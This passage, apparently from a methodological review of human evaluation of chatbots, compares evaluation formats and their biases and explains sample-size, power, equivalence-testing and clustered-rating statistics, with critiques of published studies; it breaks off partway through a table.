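
These values are rough because each standard deviation comes from only a few blocks. They still support the main finding, since a different format leads in each row. But the pairwise per-turn format's advantage in detecting fine-tuning looks much smaller than the gap between 93% and 66% suggests. Winner-takes-all scoring helps only in the fine-tuning row, where one model was far ahead.

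Another problem is that Smith and colleagues relied on an earlier self-chat result to decide which model ought to win. They took the models from *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which used self-chat to choose the minimum reply length. In that test, with about 140 judgements, the version with a minimum of 20 tokens won 83% to 17%. The 82% that Smith and colleagues found for self-chat therefore confirms the earlier result, but it is not independent evidence that self-chat identifies the better chatbot.

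The expectation about size had weaker support. In the original self-chat test, the large model beat the small one by 57% to 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The developers' 9.4-billion-parameter model also lost to the 2.7-billion version in 56% of direct comparisons. If people have no real preference between the large and small models, the 49% from the pairwise per-turn format is correct and the 60% from the Likert ratings is wrong.

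A format can also produce a high win rate by exaggerating something that matters little to users. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot tied with Meena at 50% on engagingness, but the same network won 75% of comparisons when its replies had to meet a minimum length. *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020) shows a similar effect in Microsoft's DialoGPT. Against a chatbot that could also discuss images, DialoGPT won 17% of ACUTE-Eval comparisons on engagingness, and 29% once it had to produce at least 20 tokens per reply.

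The longer replies may have been better, since very short ones can end a conversation. But if readers choose longer replies partly because they look more substantial, a side-by-side comparison will overstate how much users would enjoy them. Win rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need an outside measure, such as which chatbot people return to, though that is also an imperfect measure of quality.

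### Recency, timing and order

Later replies generally influence an end-of-conversation rating more than earlier ones. Smith and colleagues found this when they used the labels on individual replies to predict each worker's final Likert rating. They interpret it as a possible recency effect, in which people give more weight to what they have just read. It could also be sensible judgement, since a late reply can reveal that the chatbot has forgotten what the user said earlier. Either way, two chatbots with equally good replies on average can get different ratings if one of them gives its worst replies near the end.

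Single-model scores also depended strongly on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available. Smith and colleagues therefore ran all four models at the same time, since an average of 4.2 from Monday and 4.0 from Friday would be weak evidence about which chatbot was better. Li and colleagues add that the first system a rater sees affects their later ratings, so Likert scores from different papers are generally not comparable. Pairwise choices avoid much of this problem because the same rater judges both models, and any generosity applies to both.

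Pairwise raters have a different bias, caused by the order of the options. Liu, Lange and colleagues found that workers selected the first reply on the screen 55% of the time and the other 49% (some workers could select both). Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring either model, but choices unrelated to quality still pull the win rate towards 50% and make a real difference harder to detect.

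### Forced choices and approval

Liu, Lange and colleagues at Amazon examined what happens when workers do not have to choose a best reply. They used four chatbots based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and made no assumption about which was best. Workers chatted for at least ten turns. In one version, they had to select the better of two replies at every turn. In the other, they selected any they found appropriate, which could be both or neither. If they selected neither, the conversation continued with a random reply or one the worker wrote.

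The two versions gave different results for one pair of models. When workers had to choose, they preferred the baseline model to a model fine-tuned on conversations about Wikipedia by 62% to 38%, a significant difference. When they could approve both, with a random reply as the fallback, they approved the baseline's replies 57% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 51%, a difference that was not significant. They approved both in 14% of turns and neither in 6%.

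Liu, Lange and colleagues warn that forced choices can exaggerate the difference between similar models. The forced-choice result came from only 21 conversations, so chance may explain part of the gap. Workers also answer a different question in each version. They can find both replies appropriate and still prefer one, so a chatbot can win most forced choices without giving appropriate answers much more often.

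Approval rates depend partly on what other replies workers see, so they are not absolute measures of quality. For the same baseline model, workers approved 87% of replies when they saw no alternative, about 57% when they saw one and 37% when they saw three.

In the single-model format, the smallest model ranked first, with 94% approval, although it had lost to the baseline in pairwise tests. Liu, Lange and colleagues think careless workers may be responsible. In the pairwise tests, the researchers could identify and remove workers who always clicked in the same place. With only one reply to judge, a careless worker who approves everything looks the same as a satisfied one. Each model had only 11 to 13 conversations in the single-model format, so a few careless workers could have changed the ranking.

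### Formats used in 2025 and 2026

The public ranking site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses a version of the pairwise per-turn format. Arena's *How It Works* describes a visitor typing a prompt, reading two anonymous answers, voting for one and then learning which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site selects new models after every vote, even within the same chat, and ignores votes cast when the names are visible.

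According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, both new models continue from the winning answer in the previous round. After a tie, each continues from the previous answer on its own side of the screen. A model may therefore have to continue a conversation that neither it nor its opponent wrote. LMArena found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better when the earlier answers came from models of the same family. A vote late in a chat therefore depends partly on which models wrote the earlier answers, and it cannot show whether a model stays consistent with itself.

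Petrova and colleagues avoided this by having each participant talk to two models in parallel and judge them at the end. Smith and colleagues did not test having participants judge their own whole conversations side by side.

*HAL* (2026), a study on training models to sound more human, uses a smaller test of this kind. Each of the 69 participants made five comparisons, exchanging at least two turns with each chatbot before deciding which seemed more human. They answered on a five-point scale from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B", with a tie in the middle. The median decision took under three and a half minutes, which is enough time to notice a chatbot's tone but not to find out whether it remembers things or contradicts itself later.

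Some studies still ask outsiders to compare finished conversations. *Mem-PAL* (2025), a paper on assistants that remember their users, had two students compare 80 pairs of dialogues. The students judged more pairs to be ties than did the language model used for the main evaluation. A forced-choice format such as ACUTE-Eval would have required them to pick a winner in each of those pairs.

Instead of self-chat, researchers can have a separate language model play the user, as in *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026). The simulated user can ask questions and pursue a goal, but it may not behave as a person would. To check the benchmark's automatic scores, five annotators rated 59 chatbot turns from 1 to 5, which is single-model per-turn evaluation. The annotators could see the automatic scores while they worked, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced them. Their agreement with the scores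 is weak evidence that the scores are right.

Arena ranks agents, which do longer tasks such as programming or financial analysis, using signals from single sessions rather than relying on pairwise votes. These signals include task success and what users say about the work. This is closer to single-model evaluation, and users don't have to supervise two agents doing the same job.

### What carries over to current chatbots

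Smith and colleagues' most striking result, the 93% for fine-tuning, is probably the least relevant today. It came from comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained only on Reddit, which often gave replies that did not fit the conversation. Developers now routinely fine-tune chatbots, so a test between two released models rarely involves such an obvious difference. The comparison between the large and small models is closer to a typical test today, but it included too few conversations to show which format works best.

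The effect of reply length is more likely to persist because it depends on how people read two texts side by side, but its direction is less certain. BlenderBot's minimum of 20 tokens is about one sentence, and a shorter reply can easily make the chatbot seem uninterested. Current chatbots often write several paragraphs, and a longer answer may be more informative or just tiring to read.

The conversations have also changed since the BlenderBot tests, in which workers played a character and made small talk for six turns. People now bring chatbots their own questions and tasks. Someone who asks for a recipe or a corrected letter may not know whether the answer is good until they have tried it, and all five formats collect the judgement before then.

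## How many judgements a comparison needs

Smith and colleagues compared a large BlenderBot model with a small one in about 39 conversations, too few to tell a win rate of 49% from one of 60%. Before a study starts, researchers can estimate how many judgements it needs. The number depends mainly on the true preference margin, and detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many judgements.

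### The sample size for a win rate

Suppose n raters each make one independent choice between models A and B, with no ties. If raters in general have no preference, B's observed win rate varies around 50% from study to study. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is 0.5/√n. By convention, a result is statistically significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when raters in general have no preference. For a win rate, this means being more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

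Now suppose that B's true win rate is 50% plus a margin d. The results of repeated studies then vary around 0.5 + d, with nearly the same standard error. If d were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the studies would reach significance. For 80% of them to reach it, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This gives

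d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

and therefore

n ≈ 2.80²/(4d²) ≈ 1.96/d².

The 1.96 in the last expression equals the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which gives n ≈ 2.63/d².

| True win rate | Margin d | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |

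These figures are approximate, and other calculation methods give slightly different ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that judge medical answers, gives about 114 judgements for a 65% win rate at 90% power. The figures are also minimums because they assume independent judgements. Several ratings from one person are usually correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ratings.

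### A true 55% in a study of 100

A study of 100 raters is far too small to reliably detect a true win rate of 55%. An exact two-sided test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, if every choice were a coin toss. A 60 to 40 split has a p-value of 5.7%, which is not significant at the 5% level, while a 61 to 39 split has a p-value of 3.5%, which is. B therefore needs at least 61 wins for the study to detect that people prefer it, and with a true win rate of 55% this happens in only about 13% of studies.

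Studies with 100 judgements that detect B's advantage exaggerate it. B needs at least 61 wins for a significant result, which puts it 11 percentage points above an even split, more than twice its true advantage of 5 points. The average significant win would show B at about 63%. If researchers publish only significant results, readers see these inflated wins and none of the studies in which B won 52 or 57 times. With 785 judgements, the exaggeration nearly disappears. B then needs only about 53.5% for significance, and the average significant win is 55.6%, close to the true 55%.

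Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a magnitude (Type M) error. They also describe sign (Type S) errors, in which a significant result points in the wrong direction. With 100 judgements and a true win rate of 55%, sign errors are very rare. But if the true rate is 52%, power falls to about 5%, and roughly one significant result in eight favours the model people like less.

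Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating these risks after a study as well as before it. For example, a reader who sees a 62% win rate from 100 judgements can calculate what such a study would typically report if the true rate were 55%, a plausible value for two similar models. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, however, argues that these error rates don't help researchers design studies properly or interpret their results, and that testing against a minimum effect is better. For chatbots, this would mean testing whether B's win rate exceeds, say, 52% instead of 50%. That test is harder to pass, so a study would need even more judgements.

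### Power in published human evaluations

Even smaller samples cause the same problem for larger preferences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people has over 80% power to detect this preference, but a study of 25 has only about 30%. With 25 people, an exact test requires 18 wins, or 72%, for significance, so a significant result again makes the preference look larger than it is.

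Card and colleagues calculate power by simulation, which also works for designs that have no simple formula:

1. Choose the statistical test that the study will use.
2. Assume a true preference, such as 60% for system B, and have a computer generate the choices of n imaginary raters.
3. Apply the test to these choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

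Nobody knows the true preference in advance, so they advise running the simulation for a range of values. The same runs show how much significant results overestimate the preference and how often they have the wrong model ahead. They advise against using the preference observed in the study itself as the assumed value, because power calculated this way adds nothing to the p-value.

Researchers can adapt the method to other goals. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) ranked 24 systems by having listeners choose between pairs of outputs, so it defined power as the probability of recovering the correct ranking. Simulations gave a minimum of 80 participants with 30 comparisons each. The study had 106 participants, who made 3,180 valid judgements.

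Such planning was almost unknown when Card and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on natural language processing. They found 97 experiments in which people compared models. Only 24% reported a significance test, although 63% marked the best result in a table with bold type or a star. Only one paper in the whole survey mentioned a power analysis, and it gave too little detail to show how the analysis was done.

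Card and colleagues looked more closely at the experiments that used Likert ratings, about half of the 97. In 69% of these, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% had more than 200 items. The most common design collected three ratings per item. About a third of the experiments did not state how many ratings each item received, so readers could not have calculated the power.

To find out what the common design can detect, Card and colleagues simulated three workers rating 100 items. The formula for win rates does not apply because ratings vary in several ways at once. Some items are better than others, some workers give higher scores, and workers differ in how strongly they react to the difference between two models. Published papers rarely report this variation, so Card and colleagues estimated it from several large datasets in which many people had rated the same texts.

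With the variation found in most of these datasets, three workers and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, about twice the 0.38-point difference that Zhang and Traum found between their two dialogue systems. Even with less variation between workers and items, the design was too small to detect a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale), which would have taken ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items.

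Card and colleagues chose the datasets, which came from several tasks, because they were available, so 0.2 is a rough guide for dialogue. The survey is also seven years old, but samples of about 100 are still in use. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) tests several preference-training methods with 107 people. On one set of questions, 39.1% chose the answer from the paper's own method, with a reported margin of error of 9.2 points either way.

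### How large the margins between chatbots are

Using the table of sample sizes requires some idea of which row applies. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Lee (2026) estimated the margins between pairs of chatbots from two public collections of human votes, Chatbot Arena, where visitors write the prompts, and MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts. Lee used only Arena pairs with at least 200 votes and left out ties.

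| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Judgements for 90% power at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 | 3 |
| Median margin of these close pairs | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Judgements for 90% power at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

In its introduction, the paper claims that a margin of up to 0.10 requires at least 500 judgements for 90% power, but its own formula, 2.63/d², gives 263 at a margin of 0.10. The figure of 500 corresponds to a margin of 0.072, the median of the six close Arena pairs. The three pairs with margins above the median need fewer judgements. The formula implies that every close pair needs at least 263 judgements and that a typical one needs about 500.

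The abstract also states that most comparisons have small margins and require far more judgements than researchers typically collect. In the table, however, the typical Arena pair has a win rate of about 82%, which is large enough to detect with a few dozen votes. The Arena and MT-Bench votes come from data published in 2023, when a visitor could easily get one good chatbot and one poor one. Lee adds that the pairs with many votes may overrepresent clear differences. The close pairs are probably a better guide for a developer comparing two versions of the same model.

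The estimates are rough even for those pairs. A tenth of the Arena pairs have margins below 0.082, but with only 34 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from 0.057 to 0.186. A comparison would need about 810 judgements at the lower margin and 76 at the higher one. Chance also makes the measured margins somewhat too large on average. Two models that people like equally would still show a margin of about 0.03 after 200 votes.

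This problem is much worse in Lee's data on programming, where 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. Some of these pairs had only ten votes, so any result from 4–6 to 6–4 counted as close. A model with a true win rate of 65% would get such a result from ten votes 46% of the time. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of pairs that are really close.

Lee suggests that fixed prompts make differences easier to detect, since preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as on MT-Bench. This may be true, but the data do not rule out other explanations. Nearly every Arena prompt received only one vote for a given pair of models, which makes its win rate either 0% or 100%, and one vote doesn't show whether another rater would have agreed. The median margin was also smaller on MT-Bench than in Arena, although the two collections compare different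 pairs of models.

Choosing prompts more carefully does not seem to reduce the number of judgements needed by much either. Lee replayed the MT-Bench votes, first finding the prompts on which the models differed most and then using the remaining votes on those prompts. Average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, and the procedure did not help on Arena data.

Ties increase the number of judgements a study must collect, because the formula counts only judgements that pick a winner. In Lee's close Arena pairs, the median share of ties was 21%. At that rate, a study that needs 263 decisive judgements has to collect about 333.

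### Planning from a pilot study

Lee advises researchers to begin with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, estimate the margin from it and put this estimate into the formula. In the paper's example, model B wins 56% of 50 judgements, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the main study needs 2.63/0.06², or about 731 judgements.

However, a win rate from 50 judgements has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than B's 6-point margin over 50%. B won 28 times in this pilot. With two more wins, its win rate would have been 60% and the formula would have given 263 judgements, while with two fewer it would have been 52% and the formula would have given about 6,600. Both results are quite likely if the true win rate is 56%, so the size of the main study depends largely on luck.

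The errors do not cancel out, because researchers are more likely to continue after an encouraging pilot. If they see 60% in the pilot and plan for 263 judgements, but the true rate is 56%, the main study has about 50% power instead of the intended 90%. After a discouraging pilot, they may abandon a model that people do prefer. Lee treats a pilot margin below about 0.05 as a sign that the comparison may be too expensive, but 50 judgements are too few to reliably distinguish a margin of 0.05 from one of 0.10. Pilots are better for finding out whether raters understand the question, how long they take and how often they declare a tie.

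Researchers can instead plan for the smallest difference that matters. Suppose a company is considering a new chatbot that costs more to run, and would switch only if at least 55% of its customers preferred it. Planning for 55% would take about 785 judgements for 80% power, or 1,050 for 90%. If the true rate is 60%, the study will have more power than it needs. If it is 52%, the study will probably miss the difference, but the company would not have switched for 52% anyway. A significant result would show that customers prefer the new chatbot, but only a confidence interval entirely above 55% would show that enough of them do.

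Choosing this difference requires judgement. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest asking which result would change a decision or make a researcher pursue the topic further. They accept that people will give different answers and do not consider this a defect, as long as researchers state and justify their choice.

When the budget is fixed, rearranging the formula gives d ≈ 1.4/√n as the smallest margin over 50% that a study can detect with 80% power. A study of 100 judgements can reliably detect a win rate of 64% or more, one of 400 can detect 57%, and one of 1,000 can detect about 54.4%. Lee recommends reporting this detectable margin beside the observed win rate. Readers would then see that a study of 100 had little chance of finding a 55% preference.

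### Why no significant difference does not mean no difference

If B wins 52 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 42% to 62%. This is consistent with a substantial preference for either model, so a paper that finds no significant difference has not shown that the two are equally good.

This mistake is common well beyond chatbot research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference. A researcher could therefore make two models look equal by collecting less data.

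No study can show that a win rate is exactly 50%, but a large enough study can show that it is close to 50%. For an equivalence test, researchers first state which differences are too small to matter, for example any win rate between 45% and 55%. They then run two tests at the 5% level, one for whether the win rate is above 45% and one for whether it is below 55%. If both are significant, they can conclude that the models are equivalent within those bounds. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

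Lakens describes four possible outcomes when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. With bounds of 45% and 55%, they look like this:

| B's wins | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 of 1,000 | 47.9–53.1% | 47.4–53.6% | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57.5–62.5% | 57.0–63.0% | Significant difference, not equivalent |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.2–52.8% | 51.0–53.0% | Significant difference, too small to matter |
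| 52 of 100 | 43.8–60.2% | 42.2–61.8% | Undetermined |

The study of 100 judgements could not have shown equivalence within 5 points, whatever its result. Even with exactly 50 wins, its 90% interval would run from about 42% to 58%, which extends beyond the allowed range of 45% to 55%. If the true win rate is 50%, a study needs about 857 judgements for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, slightly more than the 785 it needs to detect a true win rate of 55%. If the true rate is 52%, it needs about 1,720, twice as many, because 52% is closer to the upper limit.

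A company often only needs to know that a cheaper model is not much worse than its current one. It can then ignore the upper bound and run a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a win rate of 45% or less. If people like the two models equally, this test needs about 618 judgements for 80% power.

The same method works for average ratings. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a small model trained by reinforcement learning. Their average ratings on a 5-point scale differed by 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. This interval is within the paper's bounds of 0.25 points either way, so the models count as equivalent, but only narrowly. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the stricter 95% interval,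 which here reaches almost exactly to 0.25.

When a result is this close, a slightly different bound can reverse the conclusion. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the bounds could greatly change the share of its tests that showed equivalence. Researchers therefore have to choose the bounds before seeing the data. Drug regulators avoid the problem by setting the same bounds for everyone. Tomek and colleagues explain that two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

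### Zero failures in n conversations

Some tests are meant to find rare failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. If raters read 100 conversations and find no failures, the observed failure rate is 0%, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width. This is wrong, since a chatbot that fails on average once in 200 conversations would pass such a test about 60% of the time.

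To find a better upper limit, suppose the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

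If raters find no failures in 100 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a failure. The conversations also have to resemble those that users will have, because 30,000 requests for recipes would set no limit on how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in distress.

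The limit is a worst case and should not be used as the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it out of caution can backfire when it is used in further calculations, and recommends combining the new data with what is already known. For example, if an earlier version of the chatbot failed once in 5,000 conversations and the new one has changed little, 100 clean conversations do not justify planning for a failure rate of 3%. The earlier evidence must still be relevant, which is harder to defend after a major change in training.

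### Asking many questions at once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of cases where no difference exists. Human evaluations usually involve more than one test. Smith and colleagues asked raters three questions about each pair of chatbots, and other studies divide their results by topic, age or country. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Answers to related questions tend to agree, which usually lowers this chance, but it remains well above 5%.

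Finch and colleagues label 16 chatbot behaviours. A researcher who compared six pairs of chatbots on each behaviour would run 96 tests and would expect about five significant results even if all the chatbots were identical. A paper that reported only those five could describe a convincing but false set of strengths and weaknesses.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of human and AI feedback, applies it to four comparisons, so each needs a p-value below 1.25%. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. To keep 80% power for a true win rate of 55%, a study with four tests needs about 1,115 judgements per comparison instead of 785, and one with ten tests needs about 1,330.

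Other methods allow some false positives but limit their expected share among the significant results. They can still change a conclusion considerably. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* used such a method for its equivalence tests, and with one choice of bounds the share of tests that passed fell from 42% to 28%. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by choosing one main question in advance and treating the answers to the others as suggestions for later studies.

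Repeatedly testing the same question as judgements come in also produces false positives. Suppose researchers test the result after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 judgements and stop as soon as it is significant. Even if raters have no preference, about 14% of such studies will end with a significant result. Card and colleagues note that anyone who keeps collecting data in this way will eventually get one. To be able to stop early, researchers need to set the times of the checks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each one.

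## Why many ratings can amount to few independent ones

A study needs 785 independent judgements to detect a true win rate of 55%. Judgements are independent if, once the overall win rate is known, one doesn't help predict another. In practice, judgements often fall into groups of similar ones. For example, if a chatbot misreads the user's opening message, a rater may give all six of its replies low marks because of that one misunderstanding.

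These groups exist at several levels. Turns are grouped by conversation, and conversations by prompt or topic, which may suit one model better than another. Ratings are also grouped by rater. A strict rater gives everything low scores, and one who likes detail keeps choosing the longer answer. Kirk and colleagues' 8,011 conversations, for example, came from 1,500 people, an average of more than five each. Rater groups usually cut across the others, because one rater judges several conversations and several raters may judge the same one.

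### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two ratings from the same group. At 0, ratings from the same group are no more alike than ratings from different groups, and at 1 they are identical. If raters choose each of two models half the time overall, two choices from the same group match with probability 0.5 + 0.5ρ. They match 65% of the time when ρ is 0.3, compared with 50% when ρ is 0.

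Suppose a group contains m ratings, each with variance σ². The variance of their average combines the m separate variances with m(m − 1) terms for the ways each rating varies together with the others:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If m ratings, each with variance σ², were independent, their mean would have variance σ²/m. A correlation of ρ between every pair of ratings multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) traces this factor, called the design effect, to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent ratings whose mean would be equally precise.

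| | 100 conversations, six rated turns each | Ten dialogues, 20 raters each |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 600 | 200 |
| ρ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Design effect | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Effective sample size | 240 | 42 |
| 95% margin of error if the ratings were independent | ±4 points | ±7 points |
| Actual 95% margin of error | ±6 points | ±15 points |
| False positives if the test ignores the groups | 22% | 37% |

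The margins are for a win rate near 50%. The last row shows how often a test at the 5% level would find a difference between two equally popular models if the researchers treated every rating as independent.

The ten dialogues lose more information despite their lower ρ because each group is larger. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ, so ten dialogues with a ρ of 0.2 are worth at most 50 independent ratings, however many raters score them. Doubling the raters to 40 per dialogue raises the effective sample size only from 42 to 45, while spreading those 400 ratings over 20 dialogues raises it to 83.

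Researchers can use the design effect to plan a study, though they have to guess ρ beforehand. To detect a true win rate of 55% with the six-turn conversations, they need about 785 × 2.5 = 1,960 rated turns, or 327 conversations. Card and colleagues' estimates of variation in earlier rating studies imply a ρ of about 0.12 in their high-variance setting and 0.24 in their low-variance one, for two people comparing the same pair of texts. The value of 0.2 for the ten dialogues is therefore realistic.

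### Ten dialogues and 984 evaluations

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), a recent study of preference training, has almost exactly the second design. It trains chatbots to show chosen levels of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. In the last stage, a language model scores candidate replies for naturalness and for how well they match the intended personality, and the chatbot learns from pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. The paper compares this method, also called FATE-5, with four other ways of controlling personality.

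The human evaluation used dialogues between two agents with different personalities, generated by applying each method to Meta's Llama 3 8B. Workers read a dialogue, chose the speaker who showed more of a particular trait and rated how natural the conversation was. 59 workers gave 984 evaluations. But each method had only ten dialogues, one per topic, and about 20 people rated each, so a method's score comes from nearly 200 evaluations of the same ten texts.

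Some of the differences are large enough to be credible even with so few dialogues. On a naturalness scale of 0 to 100, FATE-5 averaged 67.8 and steering vectors, a method that directly alters the model's internal activity, averaged 20.2. Each dialogue contributes about a tenth of the average, so changing one can move the average by about 10 points at most. It would take at least five unrepresentative dialogues to produce the 47.6-point gap.

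Smaller differences are much less reliable. FATE-5 scored 1.6 points higher on naturalness than DPG, the next-ranked method, but one slightly better dialogue could reverse that lead. Workers identified the speaker with more of the trait 78.7% of the time for FATE-5 and 78.5% for steering vectors, so FATE-5's first place on this measure means little.

Cho and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole dialogues instead of individual evaluations, which correctly treats 20 opinions of one dialogue as a group. However, their results table shows only the averages, so readers can't see which differences the intervals support.

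The average naturalness ratings from two halves of the workers matched closely, with a split-half reliability of 0.94 after correcting for the smaller group size. Individual raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45. If ρ is the reliability of a single rating, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of m ratings is mρ/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which gives 0.94 for m = 20 and ρ = 0.45.

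The denominator of that formula is the design effect. When raters agree about a dialogue, their average is a reliable score for that dialogue, but each additional rater adds little information about the method. A reliability of 0.94 means that another 20 workers would probably give these 50 dialogues similar scores, not that another ten dialogues from the same method would score similarly. The alpha of 0.45 includes the large differences between methods, so it is the wrong ρ for calculating the precision of one method's score. Ratings within one method are probably less correlated.

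The five methods used the same ten combinations of topic and personalities, so none received easier topics. But each method wrote only one dialogue per combination. If a method's dialogue about travel was poor, readers cannot tell whether it handles travel badly or happened to produce one bad conversation. Two topics per trait are also too few to show which traits a method expresses well.

Three language models judged 100 dialogues per method and rated FATE-5 as more natural than describing the personality in a prompt, by 43.0 to 39.4. The human raters, who judged ten dialogues per method, preferred prompting, by 74.4 to 67.8. It is unclear from the averages alone whether people and language models judge naturalness differently or whether the ten dialogues were unusual. Comparing human and model scores on the same ten dialogues per method would help separate these explanations.

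### Averaging, resampling and modelling

The simplest way to handle grouped ratings is to average within each group. Researchers reduce each six-turn conversation to one number, such as the share of turns that favour model B, and run an ordinary test on the 100 numbers. They do not need to know ρ, because any resemblance between turns shows up as larger differences between conversation averages. The winner-takes-all scoring that Smith and colleagues used also produces one result per conversation, but it discards how far the winner led.

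Averaging the ratings within each conversation assumes that the conversations are independent. If 20 workers held five conversations each, researchers should average again within each worker, leaving 20 numbers. Averaging within conversations also gives a two-turn conversation as much weight as a twenty-turn one, which is appropriate for measuring the typical conversation but not the typical reply.

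A cluster bootstrap keeps the individual ratings but resamples them in groups:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the 100 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the ratings that belong to each conversation drawn.
3. Calculate the win rate.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the win rates as the confidence interval.

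Resampling whole dialogues works for unequal groups and for statistics that have no simple formula. It assumes that there are enough dialogues, that they are independent, and that they represent the ones that matter. With ten dialogues, the interval is nearly a fifth narrower than one from the t-distribution, the usual correction for small samples. Resamples can also leave out whole categories. If the ten dialogues include two for each of five traits and researchers draw without regard to trait, nearly half of the resamples will omit at least one trait. Running 10,000 resamples makes the calculation more stable but does not add any dialogues.

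Resampling conversations also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of raters. If the same three people rated every conversation, every resample contains those three people. Researchers can resample raters as well, but three raters are too few to show how much people differ.

Mixed-effects models handle raters and conversations together. For numerical ratings, Card and colleagues use a model of this form, in which x is 0 for model A and 1 for model B:

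rating = β₀ + r₀ + c₀ + (β₁ + r₁ + c₁)x + e

Here β₀ is the average rating of model A, and β₁ is the average advantage of model B, which researchers want to estimate. r₀ is how generous a rater is in general, and c₀ is how well both models do on an item, such as a prompt. r₁ is how much more than the average rater a given rater favours model B, and c₁ is how much larger model B's advantage is on a given item than on the average item. The remaining variation is e. When raters choose between two answers, researchers can use a logistic version that predicts the probability of choosing B, with ties split or left out.

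The terms r₁ and c₁ matter most for precision. If every rater judges both models on the same items, a rater's general generosity cancels out of the comparison, but a liking for model B's style does not. Leaving these terms out assumes that all raters have the same preference and makes the result look more certain than it is.

If R raters judge N items and each model receives n ratings, the variance of the estimated difference between the models is approximately

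Var(r₁)/R + Var(c₁)/N + 2Var(e)/n.

Only more raters can reduce the first term, and only more items can reduce the second. The next table applies this formula to the standard deviations from Card and colleagues' high-variance setting, which are 0.11 for r₁, 0.14 for c₁ and 0.26 for e on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power.

| Raters | Items | Raters per item | Ratings per model | Detectable difference |
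|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.19 |
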